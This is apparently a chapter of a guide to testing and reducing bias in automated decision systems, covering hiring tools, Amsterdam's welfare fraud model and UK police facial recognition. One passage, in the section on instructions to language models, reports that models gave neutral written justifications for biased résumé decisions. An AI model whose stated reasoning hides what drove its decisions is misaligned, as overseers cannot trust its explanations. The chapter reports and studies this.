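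Suppose a tool selects 30 of 60 men and 11 of 30 women. The selection rates are 50% and 37%, so the impact ratio is 0.73, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But p is 41 ÷ 90 = 0.46, the typical chance gap is about 0.11, and z is 0.13 ÷ 0.11, or about 1.2. If the tool favoured neither sex, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. With ten times as many people, 300 of 600 men and 110 of 300 women selected, the ratio is still 0.73 but z rises to about 3.8, and chance would very rarely produce such a gap.

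In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a tool selects 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, z is about 2.8 but the ratio is 0.96. The gap is probably real, but it is much smaller than one that would trigger the four-fifths rule. A report needs both the ratio, which measures the size of the gap, and the test, which measures how surprising the gap would be if the underlying selection rates were equal.

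Measured fairness also depends on which decisions the analyst adds together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics scored between 2018 and 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position recommended some of the applicants. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

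Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because the US guidelines assess impact job by job. Of the 772 positions where at least 30 Black applicants had reported their race, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

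Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps, because a group that does badly in one job may do well in another. A vendor with many customers should therefore test each customer's model and cut-off before release.

### Small groups and combined traits

Testing one trait at a time can also hide a gap. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 Black women, 30 of 100 Black men, 30 of 100 White women and 50 of 100 White men. The selection rate is 40% for women, men, Black applicants and White applicants, so the ratio is 1 whether the test compares by sex or by race. Yet Black men are selected at only 0.6 times the rate of White men.

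Testing every combination of two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands means testing 40 groups, so a sample of 1,000 applicants would average only 25 per group.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, adapt the test to the size of the group. They compare each group with everyone outside it and count the selected and rejected people on both sides. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a test closely related to the z-test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method. By default, this method starts by treating every mix of outcomes as equally plausible, then updates on the data. They draw many plausible pairs of selection rates from the result and report a violation if the middle 95% of the differences between the two rates excludes zero.

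Their paper criticises fixed thresholds, including the four-fifths rule, which it describes as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between two rates. The rule in fact requires the ratio of the lower rate to the higher to be at least 0.8. Selection rates of 10% and 5% differ by only 0.05 but have a ratio of 0.5, so a tool with those rates would pass the paper's version and fail the actual rule. The criticism still holds, because neither version accounts for sample size.

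Some groups are too small for any test to detect a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how extreme the results would have to be to reach significance at the usual 5% level. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten shows a significant disadvantage only when at least nine of them are rejected. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, because the probability of rejecting 35 out of 35 by chance is about 2.5% (0.9³⁵). A tool this selective could therefore reject every member of a group of 20 without failing the test.

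A result of "no significant difference" in such a group doesn't show whether a difference exists. The EEOC's Guidelines suggest looking at evidence from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. Reviewers can also read the group's rejected applications one by one.

### Correcting for many tests

An analyst who runs 40 independent tests at the 5% significance level on a perfectly fair tool has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Comparing every group with the most selected one makes false alarms more likely, because that group's selection rate may be highest partly by chance.

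The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It prevents most false alarms but misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results it flags. The analyst sorts the p-values, which give the probability of a gap at least that large by chance, from smallest to largest. The limit for the k-th of m values is 0.05 × k ÷ m. The analyst finds the last value within its limit and flags it and everything before it. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the analyst flags the first three. The Bonferroni correction, with a limit of 0.01 for every test, would flag only the first.

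The correction changed the pymetrics results considerably:

| Group | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Bommasani and colleagues used the corrected figures for their main results but noted that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much for enforcement, because an agency can investigate a single employer. Checking a false alarm before release takes a few days, while a missed gap can affect thousands of applicants. This is a reason to investigate gaps that appear in the uncorrected results but report as findings only those that remain after correction.

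### When nobody recorded the trait

All these tests require data on which group each person belongs to. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Employers decided whether the vendor could ask applicants for this information, and some may have collected it themselves.

Asking people which group they belong to gives the most trustworthy labels, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B, so the true ratio of selection rates is 0.6. If half of the rejected people in group B don't state their group and everyone else does, the analyst sees 300 selections among 650 people in group B, or 46%, and calculates a ratio of 0.92. Employers can reduce this problem by asking before the decision, explaining why they are asking, and keeping the answers from anyone who makes the decision.

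Bommasani and colleagues did not fill in missing race data, and they expect their results to understate total adverse impact. That seems right for the number of people and positions affected. But the share of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, depending on who chose to report their race.

Another option is to infer the trait. A common US method estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Some of the resulting labels are wrong, and random errors make groups look more alike. In the example above, if the method put 30% of each group in the other one, the apparent selection rates would be 44% and 36%. The ratio would be 0.82, so a tool with a true ratio of 0.6 would pass the four-fifths rule.

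Errors are not always random. If the method mostly mislabels people in group B who live in wealthier areas, and the tool favours those areas, group B will appear to fare worse than it does. An analyst should check the method against a sample of people who stated their group, and keep the probabilities instead of assigning each person to one group. Names and addresses are a much poorer guide to disability or religion.

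A trusted third party can also hold the sensitive data, link them to the tool's decisions and return only totals for each group. The employer never sees an individual's trait, which helps where the law restricts the use of such data. Linking introduces errors because people who changed their surname, many of them women, and people who move often are harder to match. The third party may also define groups differently, or withhold totals for small groups to protect privacy, which removes the groups that were already hardest to test. It should report the share of unmatched records separately for selected and rejected people, because a difference between the two distorts the ratio.

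### Paired tests for language models

A language model that reads résumés may not be given an applicant's race or sex, but names, clubs and ways of writing can reveal both. Paired tests check whether these clues affect the model's output by giving it two applications that are identical except for one clue.

The idea comes from studies of human employers. In one study, which Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed, researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The companies discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names for about 7% of positions.

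Testing a model this way takes few resources but needs careful design. Each group needs many names, because a name also suggests age and social class. The test should use the same instructions, job description and cut-off that the employer will use. Dialect is harder to vary than a name because rewriting a cover letter can change its meaning or how skilled the writer seems, so fluent speakers should check both versions.

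Many language models also give different answers to the same text. The analyst can run identical applications twice to measure how often the decision changes by chance, then compare the effect of changing the name with that rate.

Suppose an analyst runs 1,000 pairs. The model advances both versions in 420 pairs and neither in 500. In 50 pairs it advances only the version with a name common in group A, and in 30 only the one with a name common in group B. The pairs with matching results say nothing about which name the model favours, so McNemar's test uses only the other 80:

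z = (50 − 30) ÷ √(50 + 30) = 2.2

The selection rates are 47% and 45%, a ratio of 0.96. A z-test that ignored the pairing would give a z-score of about 0.9, which is not statistically significant. The paired test detects a small preference because both versions have the same qualifications.

Barach, an independent researcher, applied a similar idea to tables of data rather than language models. The method changes a person's protected traits, and close stand-ins for them, to the values of the advantaged group, then scores the person again and flags the decision if it changes. In a test on US census records that used high income as a substitute for a hiring decision, reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the people the method counted as harmed, compared with 6% when people were chosen for review by group membership.

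Barach defines a harmed person as one whose rejection reverses on rescoring, so these figures measure how well the method sorts its own flags, not whether an independent judge would agree with them. Correcting the flagged decisions left the impact ratio short of parity because features that Barach had classed as merit still contained information about the protected traits.

Name-swap tests have the same weakness. The pymetrics games contained no names, and the models built from them still had adverse impact in some positions. A language model might give the same score whatever the name but score unbroken work histories higher, which would disadvantage many mothers. A paired test that varied only names would miss this, so an employer also needs selection rates for real or realistic applicants.

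Ferrara describes a check in which an analyst calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions alone. This can expose a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the groups' totals come out equal. Accurate predictions don't prove unfair treatment, because if one group has more years of relevant experience, the contributions will differ even when the model treats experience the same way for everyone.

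### Why the limits come first

The analyst must choose the measure, the groups, the jobs to pool, the cut-off, the correction and how to treat missing data. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a combination that passes, perhaps without meaning to cheat. For example, the hiring tool with the 0.53 impact ratio passes if the provider reports error rates instead. Similarly, Vadlamani and colleagues used one auditing tool on COMPAS and confirmed both ProPublica's claims and the developer's, depending on which definition of fairness they gave it.

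The remedy is to write down the choices, with reasons that refer to the map, before anyone runs the test. The welfare agency might decide that the main harm is wrongly flagging honest claimants, and therefore compare false positive rates by group and by district. It would also set the largest gap it will accept and name who can delay the release if the tool exceeds it. Later changes are sometimes necessary, but the record should give the date and reason for each one and keep the original result.

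The plan should include the sample size. If selection rates are 50% and 40%, exactly at the four-fifths threshold, an analyst needs nearly 400 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. Rates of 10% and 8% have the same ratio, but detecting that gap takes about 3,200 applicants per group. A team that can't reach the required sample size for some group should agree in advance to record the result as "not enough data" and to decide separately whether to release the tool for that group.

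## Reducing bias, and checking that the remedy works in use

When a test finds a larger gap than the plan allows, the team needs to know the cause before it picks a remedy. A model may make more errors for one group because the training data included too few of its members, because base rates differ, or because past decision-makers judged that group unfairly. These causes call for different remedies, but software that adjusts a model until the gap closes treats them all alike. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) therefore doubts that such software will usually prevent discrimination. The study includes interviews with 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector, none of whom used such software.

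### Why removing the trait does little

Many teams start by deleting race or sex from the model's inputs. This stops the model from using the trait directly, but other inputs often contain the same information. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of group B but only 20% of group A live in the north of a city. Anyone who knows a person's address can guess their group correctly 80% of the time. If the team deletes the address too, a combination of rent, school and commuting time may predict the group almost as well. Weerts explains that as long as the trait is associated with the target and the model is accurate enough, the predictions will reproduce the association.

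*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) includes an unplanned comparison of models with and without race as an input. Two parts of the study used the same 18,692 law school records to predict who would pass the bar exam, but only one included race. The gap between the racial groups' predicted pass rates was 35.1 percentage points with race and 34.2 without it. In a simpler type of model, the gap was 32.9 points either way.

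Deleting every proxy is rarely practical, because many, such as years of experience, are also relevant to the decision. A team should still keep the trait in a separate file for testing.

### Changing the data

If a model is less accurate for one group, more data on that group or a new variable may help. For example, a heart disease model without data on diabetes during pregnancy lacks an important predictor for women. Adding data or variables is the remedy least likely to reduce accuracy, but new variables are often expensive to collect.

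Fraud data are also limited because agencies usually know the truth only about people they chose to investigate. Weerts usually recommends collecting a new dataset from a random selection of cases. That means investigating some people nobody suspects, so an agency has to justify the intrusion. If the old records cover every kind of case but in the wrong proportions, reweighting them may be enough.

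Reweighting makes some records count for more than others during training. In a widely used version by Kamiran and Calders, the weight is

weight = share of records expected if group and outcome were unrelated ÷ actual share of records

In the earlier hiring example, 500 of the 1,000 people in group A are qualified, as are 200 of the 1,000 in group B. Each qualified person gets a weight of 0.7 in group A and 1.75 in group B. Each unqualified person gets a weight of 1.3 in group A and about 0.81 in group B. The weighted data then contain 350 qualified people in each group, so the model no longer learns that group B is less qualified.

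That is an improvement only if the original difference was wrong or irrelevant. If managers underrated group B, the weights correct the total, but only new assessments can show which people the managers misjudged. If the difference was real, the model learns something false and becomes less accurate. Narla cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled data appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study.

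All these methods require data on group membership. In Europe, data protection law restricts the use of data on sensitive traits such as ethnicity. The AI Act makes an exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems, but Weerts expects that courts will have to decide when the exception applies.

### Constraining the training

A developer can also change what the model optimises during training:

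quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ. A larger value puts more weight on closing the gap and usually reduces accuracy more. In adversarial debiasing, a related method, a second model predicts each person's group from the first model's output, and training penalizes the first model whenever the prediction is correct.

These methods need data on the trait during training but not necessarily when the model scores a new person. They also need access to the training process, which a deployer that buys its software rarely has. They don't help much if the problem is a lack of data on one group. Training can also meet the constraint by making the model worse for the group that was doing better, which Weerts and others call "levelling down".

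### Changing the thresholds

A deployer that can't retrain a model can still change how it uses the scores. It might invite men who score at least 0.6 and women who score at least 0.5. Software can search for the pair of cut-offs that satisfies a fairness constraint with the least loss of accuracy.

Setting different score cut-offs for different groups is technically the easiest remedy and often the hardest to defend in court, because it treats two people with the same score differently based on a protected trait. Dutch law generally forbids this, with an exception for proportionate measures that reduce actual disadvantages faced by women or ethnic minorities. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The method also requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made.

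### Eight evaluations of one threshold method

Narla tested this remedy by applying ThresholdOptimizer, a program from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, to eight prediction tasks. Each task used two or three standard types of model, making 21 combinations of task and model. The table shows the largest gap between any two groups' rates of positive predictions, before and after the program tried to equalise those rates.

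| Task (groups compared) | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS reoffending scores (race) | 54.5 → 71.4 points | 56.8 → 71.4 | 85.7 → 57.1 |
| Income (race) | 30.1 → 34.8 | 29.0 → 19.3 | 30.2 → 37.3 |
| Bar exam, race among the inputs (race) | 32.9 → 1.1 | not tested | 35.1 → 3.0 |
| Bar exam, race left out (race) | 32.9 → 1.0 | 33.6 → 1.2 | 34.2 → 1.4 |
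| School mathematics (sex) | 21.2 → 1.0 | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.7 → 21.5 |
| Use of health care (race) | 6.9 → 1.3 | 8.9 → 25.3 | 9.2 → 1.3 |
| Consumer loans (income) | 1.8 → 1.9 | not tested | 2.4 → 1.8 |
| Agricultural loans (type of business) | 0.5 → 1.6 | not tested | 0.9 → 3.1 |

Nine of the 14 combinations that started with a gap above 20 points improved, while three of the four that started below 5 points got worse. Narla concludes that the constraint tends to help where the initial gap is large and can do harm where it is small.

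The raw count understates the evidence for the benefit. Four of the five failures among the large gaps were in the COMPAS and income tasks, where tiny groups determined the result. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, all six models in those two tasks improved, which raised the count to 13 of 14.

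The fifth failure was the random forest for school mathematics. The program had chosen its thresholds on the model's training records, which a random forest fits almost perfectly. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the final gap fell from 36.3 points to 0.7. The method therefore needs separate data for choosing thresholds. The count also includes the bar exam records twice, so the tasks come from seven independent sources.

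The evidence of harm is weaker. Of the three small gaps that grew, one grew by a tenth of a point. The other two come from the agricultural loans, where the groups are types of business, not people with a protected trait. Those two cases show that the program can create a gap where there was almost none, but not how often that would happen to people.

The consumer loan task shows a more serious problem. Gradient boosting originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After the remedy, the ratio was 0.97, but the predicted default rate had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. A lender that refused everyone flagged by the new model would treat the income groups about equally, but it would turn away far more borrowers in each group.

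The constraint may not be the only cause of that increase. The original models used an ordinary cut-off, while ThresholdOptimizer was also set to recognise borrowers who default and those who repay equally well, which can produce more flags by itself. Narla did not test that change separately. The change may also have contributed to the losses in accuracy, which ranged from 1 to 16 percentage points in the bar exam task without race, although all three models there reduced the gap by almost the same amount.

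### Changing the process, or not using the system

Sometimes changing how an agency deals with people is a better remedy than changing the model. One of Weerts's interviewees described groups of citizens whom an agency checked more often because they submitted the wrong documents or didn't know about a payment they owed. Clearer information could prevent those mistakes. An agency could also respond to a flag by sending a letter asking for the missing document before it considers an investigation. These changes require staff time and records of why people get flagged. They raise fewer legal problems than separate thresholds because they can apply to everyone.

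An organisation can also decide not to use the system, or a court can make that decision. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, did not strike a fair balance between fraud detection and privacy, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025). When a system like this is stopped, someone still has to choose which claims to check, and whatever method replaces the system needs testing too.

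### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried most of these remedies on one system. Between 2019 and 2023 the city developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been choosing the applications themselves, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a mistaken investigation is a burden even if the person later receives the benefit. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones and no bias against vulnerable groups.

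The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and obvious proxies such as postcodes. The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers' errors, by contrast, more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

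Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much the choice of measure mattered:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was less reliable for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants in these data warranted an investigation. Because these base rates differ so much, the measures are bound to conflict. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

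The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those from applicants with a Western nationality and less to the rest. It did the reverse for applications that had not warranted investigation. This almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

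In mid-2023 the city used the new model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the pattern reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot.

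Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The model had learned mostly from suspicious cases, more than half of which warranted investigation, while the pilot covered every applicant. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not which groups received them. Some of the reversal could be chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the difference would not be statistically significant. At 18% and 22%, it would be borderline. Running the original model on the same applications would help separate the effect of the reweighting from the effect of the new applicants.

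The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive traits. The entry describes the pilot as a future test and lists the system as out of use. It includes the result of the earlier test but not that of the pilot.

### Two readings of the Amsterdam case

The safeguards arguably worked, since the city tested its model, compared it with its caseworkers, piloted it on a limited number of people and stopped when the results were bad. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes several people involved who thought the city should have continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that the city had gone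 back to a process it knew to be biased. The city had promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times.

The other reading is that the project was unsound from the start. The city's Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to stop in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot ended. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave other groups, such as migrant women, worse off. He also objected to judging people by data about others' past behaviour, and asked why the city didn't look for people entitled to benefits who had not applied.

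The pilot supports part of each reading. The city detected the problem, but only after investigators had begun to act on the model's flags, and its earlier tests had given a misleadingly good result. De Zwart's warning about other groups proved right for parents. But the council's objection about proportionality would have applied even to an unbiased model, so no bias test could have resolved it. The city had to decide that question before it spent roughly €500,000 on development.

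### Instructions to language models

Employers that use a language model to screen résumés usually can't retrain it, so many add an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this works outside simple experiments. They gave models real résumés with the names changed to suggest a different race or sex, along with one of four anti-bias instructions. The models showed little bias in a simple setting. With added details such as a company's name, its description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

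Bias appeared again when Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a subtler clue, membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black or a mostly White college. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications for biased decisions, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

Later studies mostly found instructions unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese résumés and told five models to ignore names and gender, but all five continued to favour women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that no instruction it tried worked consistently. Asking a model to explain its reasoning also made it 15% to 26% less likely to hire anyone. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested anonymised résumés containing subtle cultural clues, found that asking for reasons reduced bias in some models and increased it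 in others.

Comparing groups can miss another side effect of instructions meant to reduce bias. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers with those they gave without information about race or gender. The instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from those given without that information and sometimes reversed the bias. The paper proposes having the model answer without the information instead. This is a sensible default, but a résumé can still contain clues to race or gender, such as the name of a college.

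### Editing a model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing what happens inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about two groups and used the difference to find a direction that corresponds to race or sex. They then adjusted the activations as the model read each résumé:

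new activation = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction scaled to length one, *v*·*u* measures how far *v* lies along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every candidate to that midpoint and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%, even though the researchers found the directions using invented texts instead of résumés. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% in two models and by up to 3.7% in others.

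No instruction has evidence this good behind it, but other work gives reasons for caution. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) suppressed a gender direction in models that make recommendations. The internal measure of bias improved in every condition, but the paper warns that differences in the output may have moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. *DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods of this kind struggled to equalise outcomes between groups, and proposed optimising the edit directly for that goal. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one bias can worsen others.

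Editing activations also requires access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models rarely give. An employer that rents such a model can remove names and other clues, but must then test the complete setup with its own instructions and job descriptions. It should repeat the test when the provider changes the model, because most of these results come from models that newer ones have replaced.

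### Choosing a remedy

The cause of the gap should determine what a team tries first.

| Cause | What to try first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data on a group | More records, or variables that predict well for that group | Cost and privacy |
| The model predicts the wrong thing | A new target | Better data may not exist |
| Past decisions were biased | New assessments by trained reviewers | Time, and reviewers' own bias |
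| Records cover only people selected earlier | A random sample, or reweighting if coverage is good | Investigating people nobody suspects |
| The groups' circumstances really differ | Help with the underlying problem, or a different process | Disagreement over what is fair |
| No remedy makes the system acceptable | Not using it | The replacement may be biased too |

Before settling on a remedy, the team should look for a less discriminatory alternative, which is another way to achieve the same purpose with less harm to a protected group. Such alternatives often exist because many models can predict a target about equally well overall while making different errors. The US Guidelines described earlier apply this idea to procedures that are about equally useful. In Weerts's account of Dutch and European law, an alternative can count as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or is slightly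 less effective. A court may ask the organisation to show that it took reasonable steps to find one.

Suppose the welfare agency's tool finds 260 claims that warrant investigation, and wrongly flags 100 people in group A and 40 in group B. The provider trains 50 other versions with different inputs and settings. One finds 254 such claims and wrongly flags 70 people in group A and 40 in group B. By switching to it, the agency would miss six more cases but wrongly flag 30 fewer people. Unless those six cases are unusually serious, the agency would struggle to justify keeping the original.

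The best of 50 versions will look better than it is, because some of its advantage is luck. The provider should therefore choose a version using one set of data and confirm the result on another. It should also record which versions it rejected and why, and include alternatives that don't use a model, such as a simple rule or a random selection of claims.

The final check is a pilot. For a period, the agency could randomly assign claims to the new tool or to the existing process. Reviewers who don't know which one selected a claim would then judge whether it warranted investigation. They should also examine a random sample of claims that neither process selected, to find missed cases. The comparison should cover every group on the map, including those the remedy was not meant to help, and should measure both the total number of people wrongly flagged and the gap between groups.

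## How settings, places and people turn outputs into harm

A remedy that works in a pilot can still fail later, because the deployer can change the system's settings or use it in new places and on different people, and the deployer's staff decide what to do with the output. Any of these choices can change who gets hurt, even if the model stays the same.

### The match threshold in the UK police database

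The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs taken in police custody. When officers have an image of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, software scores each photograph for its similarity to the image and returns those that score above a *match threshold*. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people police are looking for, but also returns more people who merely look like them. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

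A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, published by the Home Office in December 2025, measured how often false matches occurred for different groups. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was false. The table shows the share of those searches that returned at least one false match.

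| Threshold | Everyone | Asian | Black | White | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
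| 0.70 | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The results are grouped by the volunteers' demographics, but most false matches came from the same group as the person searched for. At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false matches, so the groups did not differ. At 0.80 the false match rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for White women. That ratio is unstable because the figure for White women probably comes from a single volunteer. The gap of almost 10 percentage points is much more reliable. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about 5 but the gap grows to 57 points, so a report that gave only the ratio would make the lowest threshold look like an improvement.

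The strictest threshold, 0.90, misses more people who are in the database. The software found 99.0% of these volunteers at 0.80 but only 91.9% at 0.90, where it found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers. On these figures, 0.85 seems a good compromise, with 97.4% found and 0.2% false matches. But the test photographs were mostly sharp, and the laboratory warns that poorer images may need a different threshold.

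### What the police decided

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias.

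Whether the forces had a good case depends on how many of the results they lost were true matches. At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. If real images were as clear as the test photographs, most of the missing results would have been false matches, because true matches declined only slightly in the test as the threshold rose. If many of the images were blurred, the police may have lost thousands of true matches. The figures of 56% and 14% don't distinguish true matches from false ones. To find out, the police could have rerun searches at both thresholds for a sample of solved cases in which other evidence had identified the suspect.

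The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the published results suggest it was about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office states that at the operational setting the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches, and in the test that happened only at thresholds in this range. At those thresholds, at least a tenth of the searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a false match. The Home Office described the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

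The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the public did not see it until eight months later. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only a week before issuing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The database also ran version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was available, and the manufacturer, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

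The Home Office responded by buying a replacement algorithm and asking the police inspectorate to investigate, while the police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office had expected the new algorithm to be in operation in 2026, but in November that year its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces could start introducing it in 2027, and described it as "without bias". The earlier summary claimed only that the algorithm can run at settings where groups show no significant difference. In its test of the replacement, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) analyses differences in false matches below one threshold and in missed matches above another, so the police will again need to choose a suitable threshold and keep to it.

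Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that a 2023 test of the face recognition system used by London's Metropolitan Police also found a significant imbalance affecting Black people at lower thresholds.

### Where the system is used, and on whom

Even with a fixed threshold, false matches depend on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results as if the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as those arrested in England and Wales. Black women would then be about 1% of those searched for but 9% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70. White men would be 69% of those searched for and 29% of the false top matches. These figures are only illustrative, because the test database was evenly balanced and the real one is not. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can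 affect the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

Use also varies by place. In 2023–24 the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 retrospective facial searches and Police Scotland ran 3,813, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, although Scotland has more than half as many people as London. Because London has more searches and a much more ethnically diverse population, a flaw that mainly affects Black and Asian people will do more harm there than in Scotland.

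The choice of place matters even more with live face recognition, because the technology scans everyone who passes a camera. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) criticised South Wales Police for using it at a peaceful protest, where it could discourage people from attending even if it made no mistakes.

### The Rite Aid case

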